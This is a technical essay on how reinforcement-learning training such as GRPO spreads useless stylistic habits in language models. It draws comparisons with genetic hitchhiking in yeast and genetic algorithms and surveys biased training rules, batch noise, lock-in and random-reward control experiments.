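*Echo Chamber* (2025) observed one answer format take over in a small model of 150 million parameters, pretrained on a mixture of mathematics datasets with different formats. Within the first pass through the training problems, PPO led the model to write almost exclusively in the format of one dataset, TinyGSM, and accuracy rose fastest during the same period. Any convention of that format that did not help the model find answers would have spread too. In another run, the model kept some answers in a second format and reached similar accuracy,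 so one format apparently did not need to take over completely.

Training can favor a combination of style and habit that is not the best one available. In Shang and colleagues' model, when answers have no features in common, an answer's raw score grows at a rate proportional to its probability times its advantage. The score of a common style with a probability of 0.5 and an advantage of +0.1 therefore grows ten times as fast as that of a rare style with a probability of 0.01 and an advantage of +0.5. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near these mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time. A habit that comes with the common style is then strengthened well before better styles catch up.

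On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that models reasoned at greater length when they began with "Okay" or "Alright" than with "To" or "First". The difference persisted when the models were forced to start with each word in turn, so the word itself affected the length. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the success rate of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was nearly the same for each of its 20 most likely opening words. Yet GRPO-style training made the most likely word even more likely. A slight advantage for that word that lasted over many updates could explain the increase, but so could shared weights or a biased training rule.

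### Biased training rules

Some training rules violate the proof's assumptions. Shen and colleagues attribute GRPO's distortions to the way it normalizes and averages, not to the use of checkable rewards, and warn that these distortions can accumulate over training. Larger batches reduce the noise around a biased average but don't remove the bias.

**Length normalization** divides a rollout's advantage by its length, so a token's weight depends on how long the rollout turns out to be. Suppose the model succeeds half the time with or without "Wait", so the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the word, all rollouts have 1,000 tokens, and the average weight on the alternative token is zero. With it, correct rollouts still have 1,000 tokens but wrong ones have 4,000, so the average weight on "Wait" is half of 1/1,000 minus half of 1/4,000, or +0.000375. "Wait" becomes more common because the longer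 wrong rollouts reduce the penalty on each token.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the length bias as minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to each update, and more serious in GSPO. But this overall balance doesn't protect against a habit that lengthens only wrong answers, and Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that the bias can matter in GRPO too.

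Clipping treats common and rare tokens differently when training makes several updates from one batch. Suppose "So" has a probability of 0.8 and "Wait" 0.2, neither affects the outcome, and the limits on the ratio of new to old probability are 0.8 and 1.2. Successes can keep raising "So" until it reaches 0.96, but "Wait" only until 0.24. Failures can keep lowering "So" until it reaches 0.64, but "Wait" only until 0.16. The upper limit therefore favours the common word and the lower limit favours the rare one, and these effects don't necessarily cancel.

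*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves this pattern for models that concentrate most of their probability on a few tokens. The pattern persists even when rewards are random, which may help explain some odd results from that kind of training. One remedy, used in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), is to limit the absolute change in a token's probability, so that the probabilities of "So" and "Wait" can change by up to the same amount.

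Many systems use **truncated sampling**, which discards unlikely tokens to avoid nonsense. The system then draws from a different distribution than the one training adjusts. Suppose the model gives "So" a probability of 0.60, "Hmm" 0.35 and "Wait" 0.05, and the sampler drops "Wait". It then draws "So" 63.2% of the time and "Hmm" 36.8%. If the three tokens are equally useful and the average advantage at that point is +1, the average pushes are +0.032 on "So", +0.018 on "Hmm" and −0.05 on "Wait". If the average advantage is −1, all three pushes change sign.

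The advantages in a group add up to zero, but these pushes may not cancel over a batch because wrong answers are often longer. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that averaging over all the tokens in a group gives more total weight to whichever side has the longer responses. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, show that this imbalance is harmless with exact sampling but causes drift with truncated sampling.

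In one experiment, a model with 2 billion parameters was trained under two rules for responses over the length limit. When these responses counted as failures, the model's word choices became increasingly random, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell to zero by step 50. When they were left out of the update, its word choices became more predictable. The difference between the rules nearly disappeared with exact sampling. It also disappeared when the trainer computed probabilities over the same reduced set of tokens as the sampler. Of 55 training setups that disclosed their sampling method, 7 used different sets of tokens for sampling and training and did not correct for the mismatch.

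### Habits that the scorer rewards

The proof applies only to inert tokens, and a token isn't inert if the scorer's preference for it changes the score. Suppose a grader gives an average score of 0.60 to answers with headings and 0.55 to equally good answers without them, and the model uses headings 20% of the time. The average push on headings is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.008. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes this mechanism in RLHF, where human raters tend to prefer visibly organized prose, so training strengthens headings, lists and bold type. The paper suggests that em dashes could spread in the same way if raters associate them with precise writing.

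A small change in the scorer can make a useless habit useful. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, a standard format. Their default checker also accepted the last number in the response if there was no box, and the models gradually stopped using boxes. A strict checker that gave no credit without a box stopped this decline without lowering accuracy.

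Boxes had little or no value under the lenient checker, so chance alone could have moved their frequency up or down. Singh and colleagues report a drift towards fewer boxes, which suggests a systematic cause. Clipping cannot have caused the drift, because they made a single unclipped update per batch. Leaving out the box may have accompanied some other change that raised the reward, or it may have helped slightly by itself, for instance by letting more responses finish within the length limit.

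## Genetic hitchhiking and how far the comparison holds

Biologists have a mathematical theory of how useless gene variants spread alongside useful ones. The spread of a useless variant depends on how reliably it is inherited with a useful one over the generations. How much of the theory applies to language models depends on how reliably useless tokens appear with useful ones.

### Linked genes and selective sweeps

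A chromosome is a long DNA molecule that carries many genes, and most genes come in several versions, called variants. An animal inherits one set of chromosomes from each parent. When it makes eggs or sperm, the two chromosomes of each pair swap stretches of DNA in a process called recombination. Swaps rarely separate genes that lie close together, so offspring usually inherit neighbouring variants together, a tendency called linkage.

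Linkage disequilibrium is a statistical association between variants in a population. Suppose 50% of chromosomes carry variant a of one gene and 10% carry variant B of another. If the two were independent, 5% of chromosomes would carry both. If every chromosome with B also carries a, 10% carry both, and the variants are in linkage disequilibrium. Such associations often start by accident, because a new mutation arises on a single chromosome, next to whatever variants are already there, and linkage then preserves the association.

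If the mutation is useful, it may spread through the whole population and carry nearby genetic variants with it. Biologists call this a selective sweep. LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection*, a textbook chapter, shows one in HIV samples from a patient taking the drug efavirenz. Within 161 days, a resistance mutation had spread, and a single version of the surrounding sequence had replaced nearly all the others.

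### How far a neutral variant travels

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how much a sweep changes the frequency of a neighbouring variant that has no effect of its own. In their model, a useful mutation B arises on a chromosome with the neutral variant a, while other chromosomes carry either a or the alternative A. Without recombination, A disappears once every chromosome carries B. Recombination lets some copies of A survive by placing them on chromosomes with B.

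Let c be the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, s the reproductive advantage of B, and N the population size. When c is small compared with s,

> final frequency of A / starting frequency of A ≈ (c / s) × ln N

In a population of a million, with an advantage of 10% and a recombination chance of 1 in 1,000, this gives 0.01 × 13.8 = 0.138, and the exact figure is 0.134. If A and a each started at 50%, A ends at about 7% and a at 93%, although a did nothing to help its carriers. The table varies the recombination chance while keeping the same population and advantage. The last column assumes a started at 50%.

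| Recombination chance c | Approximate ratio | Exact ratio | Final frequency of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 93% |
| 0.002 | 0.276 | 0.251 | 87% |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.513 | 74% |

The strength of selection matters because weaker selection makes the sweep last longer, which gives recombination more generations to act. With a 10% advantage, B needs roughly 280 generations to go from one copy to nearly a million. Recombination can bring B together with A only when a chromosome with B pairs with one without it, which can happen about half the time on average over the sweep. LibreTexts' formula puts the chance that a given copy's line of descent avoids recombination throughout at e to the power −c × 280/2, or about 0.87. The other 13% have picked up a neighbour from the rest of the population. This estimate is close to the exact figure of 0.134.

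A sweep has much effect only where the ratio of recombination to selection is well below 1 (Charlesworth 2008, *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*). Most sweeps are therefore local. A rule of thumb in *Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* puts the affected stretch at about 0.1 × s divided by the recombination rate per DNA letter, where s is the selective advantage. For an advantage of 1%, that is up to 100,000 letters in typical regions of the fruit fly genome. In organisms that do not recombine, such as many bacteria, a sweep can remove the variation on entire chromosomes (*The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*).

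### Interference between linked genes

Linkage also slows the spread of useful variants, an effect that Bill Hill and Alan Robertson described in 1966. Suppose one useful mutation arises in one family line and a second arises in another. Without recombination, no descendant can inherit both, so the two lines compete and the population usually loses one of the mutations. It can then have both only if the lost mutation occurs again in the winning line. Hill–Robertson interference also occurs between useful and harmful mutations. As *Molecular Population Genetics* explains, a useful variant can carry a linked harmful one through the population, while the harmful one reduces the useful one's chance of spreading.

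A single GRPO update also ties sound steps to mistakes, but in a population without recombination such pairings can last indefinitely.

### Two experiments with yeast

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013) observed this in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*. They grew 40 asexual yeast populations for 1,000 generations, 14 with about a million cells and 26 with about 100,000, and sequenced each population's DNA at 12 time points. They found 1,020 mutations that reached a frequency of about 10% or more, and 253 of these spread to their entire population. Mutations in functionally unrelated genes often rose in frequency together in groups, and several groups often competed in the same population.

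In one population, two mutations had taken over by generation 545 and a third was about to. The three were in the genes ELO1, GAS1 and STE12, and cells from that generation had a 4.3% fitness advantage over their ancestor. To find out which mutations were responsible, Lang and colleagues crossed the evolved yeast with the ancestor and measured the fitness of 80 offspring with different combinations of the mutations. The GAS1 and STE12 mutations increased fitness, but the ELO1 mutation made no difference, so it had hitchhiked.

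Results from the other populations supported the same conclusion. Mutations in STE12 appeared in nine of the 40 populations and mutations in GAS1 in three, but only one population had a mutation in ELO1. Across the experiment, 24 genes had three or more mutations, while chance alone would have produced about two such genes. Selection explains this repetition, because hitchhiking mutations would usually be in a different gene each time.

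Repetition across populations helps identify the useful genes, but within a single population a neutral mutation could spread just as well as a useful one. A mutation's early rate of increase reflected both its own effect and that of the genome around it. Lang and colleagues found that among mutations that rose equally fast at the start, neutral and useful ones were equally likely to take over.

Repeated training runs are harder to interpret. If a habit grows in only one of ten runs that start from the same language model, chance is a plausible explanation. If it grows in all ten, chance is unlikely, but the habit may still be useless. Each yeast population had to produce nearly all of its mutations afresh, whereas every training run inherits the same associations between habits from the starting model. Shared weights, a bundled choice or a biased training rule could strengthen the same useless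 habit every time. Starting from different models, with different associations, would be a better test.

Some yeast experiments are closer to the language-model case because their populations start with many variants already present. *Embracing Complexity*, a review of these experiments, reports that populations adapt quickly from this existing variation, often in parallel. Parallel change is therefore weaker evidence that a particular variant is itself useful if the founders all carried it next to the same useful variant.

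Two members of Lang's team later took part in an experiment, published in 2016, that tested what recombination changes. The researchers evolved six yeast populations with sex and twelve without it for about 1,000 generations, at an effective size of roughly 100,000 cells. The sexual populations mated every 90 generations and otherwise reproduced by simple division. They adapted significantly faster. The researchers also sequenced four populations of each kind:

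| | Without sex | With sex |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations detected | 183 | 167 |
| Mutations that took over | 143 (78%) | 27 (16%) |
| Silent mutations that took over | 20 of 27 | 0 of 22 |

Silent mutations change a gene's DNA without changing the protein it encodes, so most have little or no effect. In the asexual populations, they spread through the whole population almost as often as other mutations. Even clearly harmful mutations sometimes did so, but the researchers found no such case in the sexual populations. Eleven rounds of mating in 1,000 generations were enough to separate most hitchhikers from the mutations that had carried them.

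A mutation in the gene MET2 took over a sexual yeast population, although it was harmful when researchers put it into the ancestor. It was useful in the evolved yeast because other mutations had changed its effect. Researchers could likewise misjudge a language model's habit if they tested it only in the starting model.

Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016), in *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, warn that finding a mutation in a successful lineage does not prove the mutation was beneficial. They tested the effects directly by deleting or amplifying almost every yeast gene, one at a time, and found that most of the changes were neutral or harmful.

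### Hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in the early 1990s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually written as strings of 0s and 1s. It copies the high-scoring strings more often, cuts and recombines pairs of them, and occasionally flips a digit. Many researchers expected recombination to build good solutions from good parts of different strings.

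Melanie Mitchell, Stephanie Forrest and John Holland designed the "royal road" problem to be easy for a genetic algorithm. In its basic version, a string has 64 binary digits in eight blocks of eight, and each block earns points only when all its digits are 1. The genetic algorithm only had to find the blocks separately and combine them. But it took about ten times as many evaluations as a simple program that flipped one random digit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell.

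The main cause was hitchhiking. Once a string completed a block, its copies quickly filled the population, and the 0s elsewhere in the string spread with them. These 0s displaced 1s that other strings had already found, especially near the completed block, where a cut seldom separated the 0s from the block. The population then had to rediscover those 1s by mutation. The one-digit program compared each string with a copy that differed in a single place, so the rest of the string could not help a 0 spread.

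This is the closest computational precedent for the problem in language models, because a single score for a whole string strengthened useless digits along with useful ones. But the genetic algorithm stored its progress in the strings and copied them in large pieces, whereas GRPO stores it in the model's weights.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that describes selection of any kind, whether it acts on genes, strings or rollouts. If offspring have the same trait values as their parents, it reads:

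> change in the average trait = covariance of fitness and trait / average fitness

Fitness here is the number of offspring. The covariance is the average of the product of fitness and trait, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The full equation adds a second term for differences between parents and their offspring.

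The equation gives the size of the change whether or not the trait causes the extra offspring. In the yeast population with the ELO1 mutation, the covariance was positive because carriers of that mutation also had the useful mutations.

Applying it to language models takes some care. In the earlier example of the useless word "Easy", the two kinds of rollout can be attempts at easy and hard problems, in equal numbers. The success rates are again 90% and 10%, and the word appears in 60% of rollouts on easy problems and 10% of those on hard ones. If we treat rollouts as organisms, with each success leaving one copy and each failure none, average fitness is 0.5. The word appears in 35% of all rollouts, and 27.5% both contain the word and succeed, so the covariance is 0.275 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.1. Dividing this by the average fitness gives an increase of 20 percentage points in the word's frequency,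 from 35% to 55%.

The word spreads in this imaginary population because rollouts on easy problems crowd out the others. In training, by contrast, the developers choose the problems, so the model keeps getting hard ones however rarely it solves them. GRPO's update also has a covariance form, but it compares only rollouts of the same prompt. Within each prompt, the word and the reward are unrelated, so their covariance is zero on average.

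### Tokens are not inherited in blocks

The natural analogy treats a rollout as an individual, a token choice as a gene variant, and reward as fitness. Giving one reward for thousands of tokens then resembles selection on a genome that never recombines, where every variant hitchhikes, although the analogy fails for inheritance.

| Genetics | Language-model training | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
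| Individual | Rollout | A rollout leaves no copies of itself |
| Gene variant | Choice of token at one point | The model chooses again in every rollout |
| Fitness | Reward | Training also pushes down the tokens of poor rollouts |
| Inherited DNA | Weights | All rollouts adjust the same set of weights |
| Linkage | Tokens in the same rollout | The pairing ends with the rollout |
| Pleiotropy | One set of weights used for several behaviours | The overlap can be partial and can change |

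A yeast cell that reproduces without sex passes on its whole genome, including every hitchhiking mutation. A successful rollout only changes the weights slightly, and the model then writes new attempts one token at a time. Suppose a rare success contains both a "Hmm" that has no effect and a decisive change of method. Both get the same advantage. In later batches, "Hmm" also appears in attempts without the new method, and the method appears after other openings, so training can reward them separately. Fresh sampling separates the two as recombination separates mutations, but it does so in every rollout instead of every 90 generations.

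Free recombination, where a population reshuffles its genes completely in each generation, is a close counterpart in genetics. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* simulated 10,000 genes this way. With weak selection, the population maintained about as much information as if the genes had evolved independently. With strong selection, chance associations between genes in the finite population made selection less efficient. Small batches add similar noise to a language model's training.

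Training that imitates a fixed set of rollouts does copy text in blocks, because it generates no new attempts in which the good idea appears without the "Hmm" beside it. Picking the best of several finished models is even closer to asexual reproduction, since the chosen model keeps all of its weights and therefore all of its quirks.

In GRPO with fresh rollouts, pleiotropy, in which one gene has several effects, is a better comparison for lasting associations than hitchhiking. Recombination can separate two neighbouring genes but not two effects of the same gene. Likewise, sampling new rollouts does not separate two uses of "Wait" that depend on the same weights. It also does not separate features that come from a single choice, because the model produces them together each time it makes that choice.

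The comparison with pleiotropy also suggests a test. Lang and colleagues showed that ELO1 was a passenger by crossing the yeast and measuring offspring that had one mutation without the other. Researchers can similarly train a model on tasks that reward the useful behaviour and penalize the useless one. If the rates of the two behaviours diverge quickly, the association was loose. If the useful behaviour declines along with the useless one, the two probably share much of their machinery, at least in that model. Unlike a single gene, a network has many weights that training can adjust by different amounts, gradually reducing the overlap.

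A contributor to an online AI safety forum raised a related objection to evolutionary metaphors for RLHF. The contributor argued that hitchhiking is so common in evolution because organisms pass on their DNA in bulk, and that a network's parameters are much less tightly bound together. The contributor allowed that training might update some groups of parameters together, but expected this to be brief and uncommon.

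The objection is sound about linkage, since each weight gets its own adjustment and doesn't have to follow its neighbour as a gene does. But the objection doesn't address pleiotropy. Cheng and colleagues' measurements of gradient overlap suggest that an update to one use of a word often affects its other uses, and nothing in that mechanism makes the effect brief. The forum contributor offered the expectation tentatively and without measurements.

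Another forum post argues that selective breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers should not expect training to produce the goals they select for, because evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans use contraception. The post replies that developers choose the training text, tasks and rewards, much as breeders chose the conditions in which wolves became dogs. Breeders also have to wait for useful variation to arise by chance, while gradient descent calculates how to adjust every weight. The post concludes that training should therefore be better than breeding at removing unwanted behaviour.

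Breeding is a closer match to reinforcement learning than natural selection is, because people choose the target, but breeders get hitchhikers too. Yellow maize has less genetic variation than white maize around the gene for its colour, which suggests that selecting for yellow kernels carried neighbouring DNA along. A breeder who notices an unwanted trait can select against it, and a developer can change the reward, but a reward based only on the final answer does not discourage a habit that leaves the answer unchanged.

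## What averaging over many attempts removes

In any finite batch, the upward and downward pushes on a useless phrase's probability cancel only approximately. How closely they cancel depends on the number of rollouts, and the small remainders can add up over a long training run.

### The update as a covariance

Take a group of rollouts for one prompt and a feature that each rollout either has or lacks, such as opening with "Hmm". Let f be 1 for a rollout with the feature and 0 for one without it. The group's average push towards the feature is

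> average of [ advantage × f ] = average of [ advantage × (f − share of rollouts with the feature) ]

The two sides are equal because the advantages in a group add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every f does not change the result. The right-hand side is the covariance between the advantage and the feature. Cheng and colleagues derive the same result for any direction in which the weights can move. If four of eight rollouts are correct and "Hmm" opens two correct and two wrong ones, the pushes on "Hmm" add up to 2 × 1.00 − 2 × 1.00 = 0.

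For a word that can occur anywhere, f has to be measured against the probability the model gave the word at that point. The model writes the useless "Easy" mostly when a rollout is already on track, so the word is more common in successes. But it is no more common there than you would expect from the preceding text, so its covariance measured this way is zero on average.

### Signal and noise

Suppose a step appears in half of all rollouts and raises the chance of success from 25% to 50%. Its covariance with the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The overall success rate is 37.5%, so the reward's standard deviation is 0.484, and the step's covariance with GRPO's advantage is 0.0625/0.484, or about 0.13.

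A useless feature that also appears in half of the rollouts has an average covariance of zero, but in a batch of n rollouts, chance typically moves the covariance away from zero by about 0.5/√n.

| Rollouts | Typical chance push | Useful step's push divided by chance push |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 0.063 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 0.031 | 4.1 |
| 1,024 | 0.016 | 8.3 |

In a group of eight rollouts, the noise is larger than the signal, and the update pushes the useful step in the wrong direction about one time in five. A batch of 1,024 rollouts is realistic. Cheng and colleagues sampled that many, eight for each of 128 prompts, although they then split them into four updates of 256.

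A large batch helps only with features that recur throughout it. "Hmm" can open a rollout on any problem, but a remark about a particular triangle can occur only in the eight rollouts for the problem containing that triangle. Rare features are also harder to distinguish from noise. If the useful step appeared in 1% of rollouts instead of half, its push would be only 1.8 times the noise at 1,024 rollouts.

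The model can still learn a lot from noisy updates, because the total effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to the number of updates, while that of random pushes typically grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 updates of eight rollouts each, the useful step has gained about 13 in these units, while a useless feature has typically drifted by 1.8 in either direction. With 1,024 rollouts per update, the drift would be 0.16. These figures assume the features' frequencies stay roughly constant.

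### Cancellation in a training batch

Cheng and colleagues' cancellation hypothesis is that successful and failed rollouts push the probabilities of the words they share in opposite directions, so training mainly reinforces what distinguishes the successes. To test it, they compared the probability of every token before and after a GRPO update. Nearly half of the tokens moved against the sign of their rollout's advantage. Successful and failed rollouts had almost the same proportions of rising and falling tokens, and the changes were similar in size. Most of the reversals disappeared when they trained on successes only, so the failed rollouts must have caused them.

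In a masking test, Cheng and colleagues traced the effect to repetitions of the same word that the model had been unsure about writing. Omitting tokens that met both conditions, repetition and uncertainty, lowered a token's probability 75% of the time. Omitting tokens that met only one condition lowered it 66% of the time in one case and 43% in the other. These percentages may not carry over to ordinary training, because the test used plain gradient descent. Most training runs use Adam, whose first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient.

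They then made two updates from the same saved model and the same rollouts, one using only the successes and the other using GRPO. The success-only update mostly boosted template words, such as symbols and determiners. GRPO shifted the gains towards nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that link steps of reasoning. Since both methods update the model in the same direction on average, the extra gains for template words should be largely noise that the failed rollouts would have cancelled.

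The surviving words also tended to be more useful. To estimate how much a token contributed to success, Cheng and colleagues had the model continue 256 times from just after the token and 256 times from just before it. Tokens whose probability rose had contributed more than tokens whose probability fell, in both successful and failed rollouts. The gap was small, on a scale of thousandths, but it grew with the batch size and the number of rollouts per prompt. It shrank or reversed when nearly all the rollouts in a batch succeeded or nearly all failed.

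Common training software can interfere with the cancellation by splitting a batch at random and updating the model after each part. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group open with "Hmm" and three are correct. If the first part contains the three correct rollouts and one wrong one, the first update pushes "Hmm" up by 3 × 1.29 − 0.77 = 3.1. The second pushes it down by the same amount, but the weights have changed by then, so the two pushes don't cancel exactly.

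Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. Query-preserved mini-batching keeps all the rollouts for a prompt in the same update. Reward-balanced batching collects rollouts until successes and failures are both well represented. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
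| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The largest gain, 7.2 points, was on a model whose ordinary run collapsed during training, so part of the gain may come from greater stability. The scores measure accuracy, so they don't show whether incidental habits became less common.

### What a gradient rank of two means

Mishra and colleagues measured how much the rollouts in a group differ in their contributions to an update. They trained Nemotron-4B on GSM8K with groups of two, four and eight rollouts. Every 50 updates, they recorded each rollout's contribution to the gradient in selected layers and stacked the contributions as rows of a matrix. They calculated the matrix's effective rank, which is 1 if all the rows lie along one line and n if they spread evenly over n independent directions.

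The effective rank was about 2 at every group size. This means little for groups of two, where 2 is the maximum, but by Mishra and colleagues' count the rank could have reached 3 in groups of four and 7 in groups of eight. They conclude that each GRPO update moves the weights along only about two directions, and that extra rollouts just refine those directions.

This conclusion is loosely worded. An update is the sum of the rows, so it is always a single direction, whatever the rank. One direction in a space of billions of weights can raise one word's probability and lower another's, so a low rank does not mean that GRPO changes all the words in a rollout alike. Other prompts and later updates can add new directions. In Mishra and colleagues' runs, larger groups learned faster despite the low rank.

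The result does suggest that extra rollouts for the same prompt add limited variety, which makes it hard to tell a useful step from the useless features that appear alongside it within one group. There are also only 256 possible patterns of presence and absence across eight rollouts, while each rollout may contain thousands of tokens. Some useless features will therefore match the useful step's pattern exactly and have the same covariance with the advantage. Data from other groups separates them, because only the useful step stays associated with success.

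### How chance gains accumulate and lock in

Later groups can correct an accident only if the model still samples the alternatives. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a flow of probability between whole reasoning texts. Under GRPO, two correct texts have the same advantage, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant on average. Random differences between batches make the ratio drift, much as chance changes the frequency of neutral gene variants in a small population. Eventually one text, or a small set of texts, dominates. Quadrupling the batch size halves the random steps but does not push the ratio back toward its original value.

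In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a program that chooses between several equally good options and one bad one. With a small enough step size, a program trained with either REINFORCE or GRPO ends up choosing one good option every time. If REINFORCE training also penalizes drift from the starting model, and it converges, the program keeps choosing the good options in their original proportions. DAPO and Dr. GRPO leave out this penalty, so they lack that protection.

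Common solutions may also have an advantage that is not due to chance. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) point out in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* that under GRPO, a solution method receives total credit in proportion to how often it appears among the correct rollouts. If three of four correct rollouts use substitution and one splits the problem into cases, substitution receives three times as much credit as splitting into cases.

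Whether substitution then pulls ahead depends on how credit changes probabilities. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's model, it does not. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) uses a model in which each answer has its own raw score, and the score of the more common correct answer rises faster. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers have the other 0.5. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 and a step size of 1, the raw scores of the correct answers change by +0.20 and +0.05 on average. Both answers become more likely, but the ratio between them grows from 4 to about 4.6. This doesn't contradict the zero average push on inert tokens, which applies when every alternative is equally good. Here the wrong answers lose probability, and most of it goes to the more common correct answer.

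Eventually the rarer answer may hardly appear. An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in about one in 125 groups of eight attempts, and a training run may visit each problem only a few times. Lochab and colleagues call the loss irreversible once the answer's probability falls far below one divided by the number of rollouts, although recovery is very unlikely rather than impossible.

Both teams tried giving more credit to rarer correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues' method raised the average share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 points over GRPO on three models. Single-attempt accuracy stayed about level on two of the models and fell by 2 points on the third. Cao and colleagues also report gains when the model gets many attempts. These methods might slow the spread of habits tied to the dominant solution, but neither team measured that.

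Earlier research on reinforcement learning calls the tendency to repeat recent choices "committal" behaviour. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces it partly to the baseline. If the baseline is too low, almost any choice looks better than expected, so training reinforces it and the program repeats it. A high baseline makes the program more likely to try something else. Training only on successes is especially prone to committal behaviour because its baseline is zero. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that baselines may help more by discouraging commitment than by reducing noise.

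*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) examines how fast the alternatives become less likely when the same choice is sampled repeatedly. Under the plain policy gradient, their probability falls roughly as 1/t after t samples. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the alternatives are eventually sampled again. The natural policy gradient, a variant, can reduce their probability so fast that they may never be sampled again. GRPO builds on the plain version, but a training run can end long before a rare alternative is sampled again.

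Many researchers track this narrowing through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the available choices. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on software agents, restates a formula from Cui and colleagues:

> change in entropy ≈ −(step size) × covariance of [ log-probability of a choice, its advantage ]

Entropy therefore falls when the choices the model already favours also have the higher advantages. Cui and colleagues found this pattern throughout training with four algorithms, including PPO and GRPO. These drops in entropy compound because each update samples from a narrower model. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also found that entropy-lowering updates consistently outweighed entropy-raising ones under GRPO. Entropy can still rise without an explicit bonus when unlikely answers earn the reward,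 as *Exploration vs Exploitation* explains, so *ENVS* goes too far in concluding that it cannot.

Falling entropy does not by itself show that useless habits have become fixed. For an inert token, the average advantage is the same for every alternative, so the covariance in the formula is zero. But a low-entropy model samples fewer alternatives, including different styles, which leaves fewer chances to separate a useful approach from the habits that come with it.

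### How far averaging works like recombination

Averaging over fresh rollouts reduces chance associations between habits and reward, much as genetic recombination reduces chance associations between genes. The expected covariance between such a habit and reward is zero, and the measured covariance gets closer to zero with more rollouts.

Averaging does not remove the push from shared weights, bundled choices or scorer preference, because each push is not zero on average. Larger batches only make it more consistent. Lock-in also limits the comparison, because averaging cannot restore a phrasing that the model no longer writes, just as recombination cannot restore a variant that the population has lost.

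### Comparing training seeds

Chance habits should differ between training runs that are identical except for the seed, the number that initializes the random choices. Lochab and colleagues' toy experiment shows both the value of this test and its main weakness. Their program chose between 20 outputs, three of which were correct. When the three started out equally likely, GRPO came to favour one of them in each of five runs with different seeds. It favoured the first output in three runs and each of the others in one. When the three started with 41%, 32% and 27% of the probability of a correct answer, it favoured the first in all five runs, although that output was no better than the others.

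A habit that spreads under some seeds and declines under others is probably a product of chance. If rises and falls were equally likely, a useless habit would rise in all of ten runs only about once in 1,000 cases, but even a modest head start can make this common. Repeating the runs with larger batches gives a second clue.

| Cause of the habit's spread | With larger batches | Across seeds |
|---|---|---|
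| Chance | Weaker | Varies, unless one option has a head start |
| Shared weights | Persists | Usually the same |
| Bundled choice | Persists | Usually the same, unless chance decides which style wins |
| Scorer preference | Persists | Usually the same |

Differences between seeds can be misleading when habits come bundled in a style. If two styles work equally well, chance may decide which one takes over, and the winner brings all its habits with it. The habits would then differ between seeds even though none of them needed its own chance association with success to spread. Researchers should therefore check whether several habits rise and fall together across runs. Cao and colleagues used a single run per method for their main comparison, so it cannot show whether habits differ between runs or vary together.

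## Training on random rewards as a control experiment

Comparing runs with different random seeds can reveal a habit that spread by chance, but it cannot distinguish a useful habit from one that the training rule favours, because both tend to spread in every run. Training on random rewards can distinguish them. Researchers keep the model, problems and algorithm the same, but reward each rollout by coin toss instead of checking its answer. No word, style or method can then make a reward more likely, so the average advantage of every token is zero.

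Training on random rewards rules out usefulness and scorer preference as reasons for a habit's growth. It also rules out bundled choices and shared weights, because these pass on credit that another behaviour has earned, and no behaviour earns credit when rewards are random. The remaining explanations are chance and a biased training rule. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, as long as the researchers don't use the correct answers to decide when to stop training or which run to keep.

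### Large gains from coin tosses

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *Spurious Rewards*, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
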